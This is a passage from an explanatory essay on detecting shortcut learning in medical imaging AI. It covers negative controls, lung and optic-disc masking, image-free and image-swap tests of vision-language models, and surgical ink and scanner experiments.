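Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues make the same distinction between inspecting data and inspecting a trained model. Researchers can easily do both when the cue has a name. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) did both for view markers, exam type, scanner model and source dataset. To test the data, they compared cancer rates between groups and trained networks to predict each attribute. To test the cancer model, they compared its output probabilities between groups. They also checked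 whether it performed differently when the attribute suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one.

Their collection had 3,467 cancers in 120,112 US exams (2.9%) and 5,655 in 16,693 UK exams (33.9%). Ranking the exams by country alone would give an AUC of 0.77. Like the bean experiment, this calculation shows only what a model could gain from a cue. The comparisons of outputs and performance are needed to find out whether the cancer model used it.

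### Does diet share the confounders of a diagnosis?

Diet plausibly varies with region, ethnic background, income and age, but a diagnosis is often linked to how the X-ray was taken for other reasons. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues could perfectly distinguish ward X-rays from emergency ones, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Ward patients have no obvious reason to eat fewer beans than emergency patients from the same part of New York, so a pneumonia model could rely heavily on the difference between the two departments and still produce scores unrelated to bean consumption.

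A diet label would probably miss the most important confounders in the hip fracture data. The urgency of the order and the scanner were among the variables that predicted a fracture, and doctors do not consider diet when they mark an order as urgent. The label could also raise a false alarm about regional differences unrelated to fracture.

Diet is a much better control for some studies of knee pain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network that was trained on Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays from 2,877 people, and validated on 1,295, to predict patients' own pain scores. Its developers wanted to study differences in pain between racial and socioeconomic groups whose knees looked equally bad to radiologists. The same people answered questions about pain and food at the same centres, and both sets of answers may vary with background.

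If this network's scores also predicted bean avoidance among people who reported the same pain, part of its success might come from detecting people's backgrounds. Its developers would then have to be more careful about attributing the differences in pain to something in the knee. The test would take little work because the scores and the diet survey already exist.

For a hip-fracture model, a better control might be a wrist fracture from the same fall. Patients with a broken wrist come through the same emergency department, often with the same urgency, and the wrist is outside a hip X-ray. This control would share more of the confounding than bean consumption does, but it would also be closer to the disease, because thin bones make both fractures more likely and can be visible in the hip. This trade-off is common. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, researchers should first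 list the common causes of the original outcome and then look for a control that shares them, though a perfect match is hard to find.

Researchers often don't explain why they expect a negative control to share the original association's biases. The guidance paper cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3%, or about eight papers, gave this explanation. Of the 184, 43.5% didn't specify which type of bias the control was meant to address. The shared-confounder condition can't be tested directly, so readers can judge it only from the explanation.

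### Why a null result reassures little

If an arthritis model's scores are unrelated to whether patients eat beans, the model may have no bias. Or it may rely on a shortcut cue that is only loosely tied to diet, which would weaken any association the cue creates between diet and the scores.

Return to the two sites, and suppose that the arthritis model gives higher scores at the first one. Among healthy patients, someone from the first site outranks someone from the second 76% of the time, which corresponds to a shift of about one standard deviation. With 60% of the avoiders and 40% of the eaters at the first site, the AUC for predicting beans from the arthritis score is

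0.5 + (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.55.

With 100 avoiders and 100 eaters, the margin of error on such an AUC is about ±0.08, so a study of that size would usually miss a very large effect of site. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 480 people in each group. If the hospitals had recorded the site, comparing 0.76 with 0.5 directly would make the effect obvious with far fewer people.

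The same shift could matter much more for the diagnosis. If 80% of patients with arthritis and 30% of those without come from the first site, the shift alone gives an AUC for arthritis of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.63, even if the model detects nothing in the joint. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that a small bias for the control can accompany a substantial one for the outcome of interest. They add that no finite sample can prove an association is zero, and that high power to detect a small association with the control is not the same as high power to detect a small bias in the main result.

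Biases can also cancel. Suppose bean avoiders are more often at the site where scores run high, but are also younger, and the model gives younger people lower scores. Together, the two effects could leave no association between the score and bean avoidance. This is mainly a risk when the score is fixed. A network trained on the bean label can give each cue whatever weight and sign best predicts that label, so opposing cues will usually both improve its predictions.

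Retraining can also fail because the dietary survey is inaccurate or because very few people avoid the food in question, either of which leaves the network little to learn from. A positive control is a sensible precaution. If the same network, trained on the same number of images, can learn to predict sex or clinical centre but not bean consumption, the failure is stronger evidence that the X-rays contain little information about it.

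The fixed-score test, like the partial test, fails when confounding is complete, as in the first COVID-19 dataset of DeGrave and colleagues. A model that recognised only the source of each image would pass. Retraining the model to predict diet might still reveal the problem if eating habits differed between the two sources.

Negative controls are also poor at finding biases that hide a real association. If blur on portable X-rays makes pneumonia harder to see, the model's AUC falls, but testing whether X-rays can predict diet will not identify blur as the cause.

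### Correcting a bias instead of detecting it

In the vaccine example, correcting for bias by dividing 0.82 by the 0.83 for injuries assumes that poor health raises the risk of injury exactly as much as the risk of flu. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this assumption "restrictive and probably unrealistic", so the result of 0.99 is not good evidence that the vaccine is useless.

For an imaging model one can write down what the correction would require. Take a score that reflects only a single cue, and let p and q be the shares of people with the cue, p among those who have the label and q among those who don't. Using D for the diagnosis and N for the control label, the two formulas above give

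(AUC_D − 0.5) / (AUC_N − 0.5) = (p_D − q_D) / (p_N − q_N).

In the example the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the excess AUC for arthritis is two and a half times the excess for beans. Investigators can calculate this ratio if they know that the cue is the site and have a record of it, but then they could stratify by site and would not need the control. Nobody can measure p_D − q_D or p_N − q_N for an unnamed learned feature. Each cue also has its own ratio, and a cue unrelated to diet, such as urgency, adds nothing to the denominator however much it adds to the numerator.

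Epidemiologists have more refined corrections. The control outcome calibration approach, proposed by Tchetgen Tchetgen, models the control outcome from the exposure and the real outcome together:

E[N | A, Y] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂Y.

Under the method's assumptions, the causal effect of A on Y is −β₁/β₂. The main assumption is that the outcome a person would have had without the exposure captures all the confounding between the exposure and the control. The basic form of the method also assumes that the exposure changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that random error in measuring the outcome biases the result, and labels that software extracts from radiology reports contain many errors. More fundamentally, the method estimates the effect of an exposure on an outcome, but a diagnostic score has no effect on the disease. The quantity of interest is the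 AUC the model would have without the shortcut, and −β₁/β₂ does not estimate it.

Another approach, from Schuemie and colleagues, uses many controls at once. In two studies of drug side effects, they used 37 and 67 drugs with no known link to the outcome and fitted a normal distribution to the associations they found. The method then tests a new association against that distribution instead of against zero.

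Comparing results with negative controls would suit claims that a network has discovered an unexpected sign of disease, which are the claims Hill is most concerned about. Suppose networks trained on 40 implausible labels from the same knee X-rays had an average AUC of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and someone then reported that knee X-rays predict depression with an AUC of 0.70. That is only 1.7 standard deviations above the controls' average, for a p-value of about 0.1. The evidence would look overwhelming if the result were compared only with chance, because an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.01 is 20 standard errors above 0.5.

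Calibrating p-values against negative controls makes real discoveries harder to confirm, and it works only if the controls represent the biases that affect the new claim. Forty questions from one dietary survey might all depend on region and background. If patients with depression were more often scanned on a particular machine for a reason unrelated to either, the null distribution estimated from the food labels would be centred in the wrong place, and the calibrated p-value would be no more trustworthy than the original.

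## Removing the diseased region or the whole image: negative control inputs

Investigators who train a model to predict diet from a knee X-ray change the outcome but not the image. They can also keep the diagnosis as the outcome and remove the evidence of disease from the image. If a model still separates patients with pneumonia from other patients after investigators black out the lungs, it must be getting information from elsewhere in the image.

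The closest equivalent in epidemiology is the negative control exposure. *Causal inference with observational data* describes Brand and colleagues' study of smoking in pregnancy and fetal growth, which also looked at the father's smoking. His smoking should have almost no biological effect on the fetus, but it is associated with much the same family circumstances as the mother's. If both were equally strongly associated with growth, those circumstances would be the likelier explanation.

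The two conditions from *Negative controls and how to use them* also apply to a masked image. The remaining pixels must contain no evidence of the disease, but they must still contain any artefacts the model might be using. A mask can easily break the second condition. For example, a chest drain usually lies across the lung, so a mask over the lungs also hides most of the drain. A pneumothorax detector that relied entirely on drains could then fail on the masked images and appear sound.

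Brand and colleagues could only record which fathers smoked, whereas investigators make masked images themselves and can compare each one with the original image of the same patient, which is closer to a laboratory experiment. But a chest X-ray without lungs, unlike a father who smokes, is unusual, so a model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model processes normal images.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

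Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, using lung outlines drawn by software. They prepared five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the lungs blacked out along their outline
- a rectangle around both lungs blacked out, which also hides the heart
- only the lungs visible
- only the rectangle visible

They trained separate networks on each version to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs, and then tested each network on all five versions.

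When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for fluid was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle blacked out, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid, so these three variables probably don't account for all the information the networks used from the edges of the images.

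The networks trained on full images most resemble an ordinary diagnostic model. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for atelectasis, pneumonia and fluid. As the researchers enlarged the black area, AUC for most conditions fell most steeply only once the area covered most of the image.

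Some of this information could be legitimate, because the heart remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid can extend beyond the outline the software drew. The team therefore asked a radiology resident to read 75 images, 15 from each version. The images with the lungs or the rectangle blacked out contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view. So the networks were probably using something that doctors don't look for, although the resident may have missed real signs of disease.

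What the networks used is harder to identify. In one X-ray, a saliency map highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart, which makes some sense because the two often occur together. In images without lungs, the maps often highlighted areas at the edge of the picture for no apparent reason.

Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained on images with the lungs masked out to do badly at another hospital, because shortcuts are often specific to a dataset. On 22,004 NIH images, these networks had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. But the NIH images were not masked, so both the hospital and the type of image were new to these networks. Networks trained on the lungs alone did no better (0.53 to 0.60), which suggests that the change in masking accounts for much of the loss.

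### Glaucoma and shortcuts inside the region

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye, at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the hollow in the centre of the disc, called the cup, with the disc as a whole. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment on 1,345 such photographs from Chákṣu, a collection made with three cameras. The AUCs for networks trained and tested on the same version were:

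| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc and were close to chance without it, which is roughly what one would expect without a shortcut. But a model can rely on the wrong feature within the right region. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and a mask that follows the edge of the disc shows its size very clearly.

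To test for this, the researchers enlarged the masks for only one of the two groups. When they enlarged the black area on the glaucoma images, the AUC of the network trained without the disc rose. The network trained on the disc alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, but size alone probably doesn't explain so large a jump. Enlarging the visible area also exposes a thin ring of retina around the disc, and the network may have reacted to this ring, which it had never seen in training. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained without the disc, so its result is better evidence that mask size affects performance.

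The shortcut may have come from the labels. Five experts labelled the photographs, and Sourget and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians tend to misjudge large discs as glaucoma and small ones as healthy. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relied on it would make more errors in some groups than in others.

Masking exposed shortcut learning in chest X-rays because at least some of the useful information lay outside the lungs. It could not do so for glaucoma, because removing the optic disc removes both the disease and the shortcut. Masking has the same limitation with any artefact that covers the whole image. The networks that Dack and Dai trained could identify the source of an X-ray from the heart and lungs alone, so traces of how the image was acquired lie in the same pixels as the disease.

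Keeping only the diseased region therefore does not guarantee that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* describes four networks trained on a version of COVIDx in which the researchers had masked everything outside the lungs. Masking did not change performance on images from the same sources. The networks detected 80% to 87% of the COVID-19 images from those sources, but only 43% to 71% of those from Valencia. The paper attributes the remaining bias to overall intensity, such as contrast and noise, which this kind of mask does not remove.

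### When the evidence is not where the mask is

A model can also succeed on masked images because the disease is visible outside the masked region. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, trained networks on 9,541 photographs from the eye clinic of University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium and tested them on another 2,643. The AUC was 0.94 with the whole photograph and 0.87 after they removed a large circle containing the optic disc and much of the surrounding retina. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.80.

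Hemelings and colleagues take this as proof that glaucoma is visible outside the disc. A plausible mechanism is that the disease thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads from the disc across the retina. Maps of the networks' attention highlighted the areas where that layer is thickest and damage is most common.

Age could explain part of the result. In the Leuven data, 82% of patients aged 80 or over had glaucoma, compared with 3% of those aged 20 to 39 and none of the youngest. Based on the published shares, ranking patients by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. If a network can infer a patient's age from the retina, it could reach an AUC not far below 0.87 without detecting any nerve damage. Comparing patients of the same age, as in the hip fracture study, would help show how much of the result depends on age.

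Success on a masked image is thus evidence that the remaining pixels are informative, but deciding whether that information is a shortcut takes separate evidence. Failure is also hard to interpret. The AUC of 0.58 without the disc in Chákṣu may just mean that the networks had too little data to learn a faint sign, since the Leuven team trained on about seven times as many photographs as Chákṣu contains.

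### The outline of the mask

The shape of a black patch can reveal what was underneath. If fluid has collected at the bottom of a lung, software that looks for dark, air-filled tissue may draw the lung's outline above the fluid, which makes the patch shorter. An enlarged heart pushes the inner edges of the two patches apart. In both cases, the masked image still contains evidence of disease, although all the lung tissue is gone.

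*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) expresses this in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image. Then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The term on the left is what a retrained network can learn about the disease from the masked image. The first term on the right is the information from the visible pixels, which is what investigators want to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third, which can offset the second, is zero whenever the mask can be recovered from the masked image, as it can with a plain black patch. The information in the mask's shape then counts in full.

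Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, proposed that the AUC on an unbiased dataset should fall to 0.5 as the lungs are removed from the images. That standard is too strict if the removed region has the shape of the lungs. They also compared brightness outside the lungs using histograms of grey levels, which avoid this problem because they don't record where pixels are and so discard the shape of the removed region. The histograms of pneumonia patients and controls formed partly separate groups in PadChest and in a labelled subset of the NIH images, but not clearly in CheXpert.

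The rectangles in *Mask of Truth* are another remedy, since they reveal the height and width of the lungs but little else about their shape. The networks still had AUCs of at least 0.74 with the rectangle blacked out, so the outline can't explain most of what they learned.

### Images unlike anything in training

Masking images creates a different problem when the model is already trained. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out a small part of an image could make convolutional networks misclassify it, regardless of which part was removed. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask rather than to what remained visible.

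This matters for the finding that networks trained on full chest X-rays did so badly on the lungs alone. They may not have used the lungs, or the unfamiliar black surroundings may have disrupted their predictions. An image without lungs also keeps more of the original than an image of the lungs alone. On a scale where 1 is identical, the network's internal features for the full image had a similarity of 0.90 to those for the image without lungs and 0.76 to those for the lungs alone. But similar features don't guarantee similar performance. For the eye photographs, the similarity was 0.97 without the disc and 0.69 with only the disc, although the networks needed the disc.

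A network can perform much better on masked images after retraining on them, because they are no longer unfamiliar. Hemelings and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors measure on the disc itself. With the largest circle removed, a retrained network explained 37% of the variation in this ratio, compared with 17% for one trained on full photographs. For glaucoma, the two approaches never differed by more than 0.03 in AUC.

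But retraining changes what the test measures, as it did with beans and beer. A network trained on X-rays without lungs shows how much predictive information the dataset contains outside the lungs, but a network trained on full X-rays may never have used that information. Retraining also lets the network learn from the outline of the removed lungs. The most convincing result in *Mask of Truth* is therefore that networks trained on full images kept much of their performance when the lungs were removed. Unfamiliar images would normally push the AUC towards 0.5, and these networks had no opportunity to learn from the outline because they weren't trained on masked images.

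### Answering questions about an absent image

Many current models are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and return a written answer. Because the question also provides information, investigators can remove the image entirely, leaving only the question.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), three of them medical. They asked each question with its image and again without it. They changed nothing else, so the instructions still told the model to base its answer on the image. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the upper end.

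The team also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain in accuracy from adding them. Most of the published counts for the two medical benchmarks below are consistent with this, but those for Gemini-3-Pro are not. The counts come from a later step of the study, which may have used separate runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Gain in percentage points |
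|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 |

Random guessing among five options would get about 20% right, so part of the accuracy without images is luck. The rest has to come from the text. A question may describe the patient, the wrong options may be implausible, or the model's training data may have included the benchmark.

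The researchers also trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays from four US health systems, with the images removed. On a private test set, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the answers.

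The comparison with radiologists shows how predictable the answers are from the wording of the questions, just as the bean network showed that X-rays contain cues about diet. We can learn little about radiology from it, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions written like those in the test, and the radiologists had presumably studied none.

How investigators remove the image also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks tested than when they did not mention this. Benchmark designers often use such explicit requests to find questions that don't need an image, so they will miss some of them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes, but they did not examine its internal workings.

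Their remedy, called B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. It also deletes many questions that do require the image, because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so about half of these questions would be deleted. The remaining questions are a biased selection because they include those whose wording points to a wrong answer. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

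A model that scores well without an image must be using cues in the questions and answers, because it has no scanner texture, side marker or chest drain to recognise. A text-only score is therefore not evidence of an acquisition artefact, and it can't show whether the model would confuse two hospitals. Like masking, the method compares scores with and without the evidence that is supposed to explain them. In both cases, a high score without the evidence means that the ordinary score is a poor measure of the ability to detect disease.

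### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, combined several controls because removing the image doesn't show how a model treats a real one. They tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier and no text input. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, such as whether pneumonia is present.

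The text-only controls show how misleading accuracy can be. MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without an image, a higher score than two of the models that had one. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it answered yes to nearly every question. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, on which any constant answer scores 50%.

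They then replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise, or with a photograph of a cat. For every question about a finding, three of the vision-language models either answered no or gave no answer. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer, and its usual reply to the cat was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". If a model always answers no under noise, its accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer is no, which does not measure how it reads an X-ray. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B still reproduced 64% of its correct answers, although the swaps described next show that it uses the image. As Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, the models that scored highly without images in *Mirage* may also use the images when they are present.

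The main test keeps the question and swaps in a real X-ray from another patient. In one version the new patient has the same label for the finding, and in the other the opposite label. A model that answers from the finding should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. Among the questions that a model originally answered correctly, let s be the share of answers that change after a same-label swap and o the share that change after an opposite-label swap. The researchers calculate

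swap specificity premium = o − s.

The premium distinguishes a model that responds to the right change from one that responds to any change. A model that ignores the image has o = s = 0. A model that changes its answer whenever the image changes has high values of both, so its premium is near zero. The premium also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for the answers to the new X-rays. By the formula used earlier for portable machines, a premium of 0.31 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65.

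| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
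| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 53.0% |

The premium for Gemma-4-26B differs slightly from o − s because it covers only the questions that the model answered under all three conditions. DeepSeek-R1-7B, the other text-only control, also had a premium of 0.

No single control would have been enough to tell these models apart. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question whatever the image, but the same-label swap alone would make it look the most reliable because it never changed a correct answer. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers in the opposite-label swap, which alone would suggest that it makes some use of the image. It changed almost as many in the same-label swap, so its answers did not follow the disease. The other three vision-language models used the image, but still gave the old answer about half the time when the new patient had the opposite label.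 Each model stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

A positive premium does not rule out a shortcut. The new patients were matched only on the label, so those with the finding may also have had more devices or more portable X-rays. A model that recognised only portable X-rays would then change its answers in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. Lotfinia and colleagues checked whether the view mattered by keeping only the 680 questions where both replacement X-rays had the same view as the original. The premiums of RAD-DINO and the three models that use the image then ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 before. The models may therefore have been responding partly to the view, although the smaller set may also have had a different mix of findings. A further test could match on devices as well.

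### Masks with a control of their own

The same study also tested masks on 452 cases, each pairing an X-ray with one box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, so an X-ray with several boxes supplied several cases. The researchers blacked out the box and, separately, an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The second mask is as unusual an input as the first, so it estimates how many answers change merely because the image contains a black rectangle. The random patches in the side-marker test on COVID-19 X-rays served the same purpose.

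Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the marked region was blacked out and 9.6% when the other area was blacked out. For RAD-DINO, the figures were 6.3% and 2.8%. RAD-DINO, which followed the label best after the swaps, therefore depended least on the marked region. It may have relied on devices or other traces of severe illness, or on real signs outside that region.

The boxes are part of the difficulty, because two radiologists who rated a sample of 120 judged that only 58 and 47 of them covered the main location of the finding. Among radiologists who answered the same questions from masked images, one changed 38.4% of the correct answers when the box was black and another changed 13.3%, so a low figure is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. On a balanced set of 200 cases, these two radiologists had accuracies of 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the models.

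Lotfinia and colleagues suggest replacing the black rectangle with an edited X-ray in which the finding is gone and the rest of the image looks normal. That would avoid both the outline and the unfamiliar patch, provided the editing software removes the disease but keeps the artefacts that accompany it.

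## Ink marks on skin lesions: changing the artefact and nothing else

Masking removes the evidence of disease and keeps the artefacts. Investigators can also do the reverse and change an artefact while keeping the evidence of disease. Surgical ink suits this because a doctor can draw on the skin beside a mole without altering the mole.

Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market. The network estimates the probability of melanoma from dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin, and was trained on more than 120,000 of them. The team photographed the same 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles with and without marks from a gentian violet surgical pen. For a third version, they cropped the images by hand to the lesion,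 which removed the ink. The percentages and AUCs below are as published, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The fall in specificity is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), whereas the rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma. Heat maps also suggested that the blue marks caused the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data, but the experiment's result holds even if this explanation is wrong.

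Cropping isolates the effect of ink less well. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, although neither had any ink, so cropping must have changed something else. It may have removed other distractions at the edge, or made the lesion larger in the frame. Without the unmarked photographs, one would have attributed 55 extra false alarms to ink instead of 41.

### Each lesion as its own control

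In an ordinary image archive, marked and unmarked lesions differ in many ways. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so even benign marked lesions probably look more suspicious than benign unmarked ones, and a sound model would give them higher scores. Stratifying by diagnosis would not remove this difference. Matching on size, colour and the patient's age would reduce it, but only if the archive included that information.

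In the ink study, both photographs show the same lesion on the same patient, so no confounder has to be measured. Positivity also holds, because every lesion appears both with and without ink. This makes the study an experiment, unlike stratification and matching, which adjust existing data.

The quantity it estimates is the average change in score when the artefact is added and the lesion stays the same:

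average effect = (1/n) Σ_i [f(x_i¹) − f(x_i⁰)],

where f is the model, x_i⁰ is the image of lesion i without ink and x_i¹ is the image with it. Epidemiologists define the average effect of a treatment in the same way, but for any one patient they can observe only one of the two terms. An evaluator can observe both by running the model twice. The result includes every route by which ink reaches the score, so nobody has to know which learned features respond to it.

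Two photographs of one lesion also differ slightly in angle and lighting. A second unmarked photograph would show how much the scores vary for that reason alone. Such variation should lower about as many scores as it raises, so it is unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms.

### From higher scores to false alarms

Suppose a model calls a lesion melanoma when its score is above 0.5. Five benign moles score 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, and one melanoma scores 0.70. One mole is a false alarm, so specificity is 80%. If ink adds 0.20 to every score, the moles score 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, and the melanoma scores 0.90. Three moles are now false alarms, so specificity falls to 40%. The melanoma still has the highest score, so the AUC is 1 with and without ink.

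The number of extra false alarms depends on how many scores lie just below the threshold. If all five moles had scored under 0.30, the same increase would have caused none.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the shift. If the benign scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after rescaling, the specificity of 84.1% without ink puts the threshold 1.0 standard deviation above their mean, and the specificity of 45.8% with ink puts it 0.1 below. Ink therefore raised the benign scores by about 1.1 standard deviations.

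The effect on AUC depends on which lesions carry the ink. Suppose ink shifts melanoma scores by the same amount as mole scores, and the two groups of scores are equally spread out. The AUC would then stay at 0.97 with ink on every lesion, fall to 0.86 with ink only on the moles, and rise above 0.99 with ink only on the melanomas. An archive in which doctors marked the suspicious lesions would make the model look better than it is. The observed AUC with ink on every lesion was 0.922, so the real shift was probably not uniform, although 23 melanomas are too few to be sure.

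The experiment also does not show how many false alarms ink causes in practice, which depends on how often ink appears. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found ink in 621 (2.5%) of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. If 2.5% of benign moles had ink, the overall false alarm rate would rise from 15.9% to about 16.8%. The increase would be much larger at a clinic that marks lesions before photographing them.

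### Conditions for a clean edit

As with the edited COVID-19 X-rays, someone must already suspect the artefact and be able to separate it from the anatomy. Ink can often be separated, but Wegley and colleagues found that it can lie on hair or on the lesion itself. Adding a line across a melanoma hides part of it, which also changes the evidence of disease. Removing ink is harder still. The team outlined the ink by hand in every marked image, but the outlines don't show the skin underneath, so software would have to invent the missing pixels.

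The edit must leave no other trace in the image, since a model might respond to that trace instead of the artefact. Drawing on real skin with a real pen meets this condition. Digital edits need a control, such as the random patches in the side-marker test.

### Imaging the same tissue twice

Scanner noise and exposure settings affect every pixel, including those that show the disease, so nobody can draw them on or crop them out. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that edited test images are valuable for localised artefacts such as medical devices but hard to adapt to scanner type.

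Pathologists can easily change the scanner and keep the tissue the same, because a glass slide can go through several scanners. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut out 480 regions, each with five aligned images. When they plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily because differences between tissues hid the differences between scanners. Most of the scanners separated clearly once they plotted each image's difference from the image of the same tissue on a reference scanner.

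They then trained networks to outline cancer and compared the outlines for the same tissue on different scanners. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. An ordinary network averaged 84.9, with 75.6 for the worst pair of scanners. Training it to give the same answer after an artificial change of colour style raised these scores to as much as 90.3 and 85.4. Giving consistency too much weight in training made the networks worse at outlining cancer, because a network can also be consistent by giving a trivial answer.

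Other paired tests have been more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports that three models gave most prostate slides the same cancer grade on all three scanners tested, and that most disagreements were of one grade. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the scanner changed the models' calibration while AUC stayed largely stable. This can happen when all the scores shift, as in the ink example, because cases then cross the threshold without changing their order.

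A computer reconstructs CT images from raw measurements, and its settings can vary. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* compared such settings in lung cancer screening. The choice of reconstruction kernel, which trades sharpness against noise, affected the AI reader's sensitivity but not its specificity. Slice thickness made no substantial difference.

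A model's output may change between scanners because one scanner shows the disease less clearly, so the change doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. The ink result is easier to interpret because ink beside a mole hides none of it and the marks raised the melanoma scores.

### Generating the missing image

Repeating a chest X-ray on another machine would expose the patient to more radiation, and the patient would have moved and taken another breath. Researchers therefore train generative models to produce the second image, called a counterfactual image because it is meant to show what the X-ray would have looked like under other conditions.

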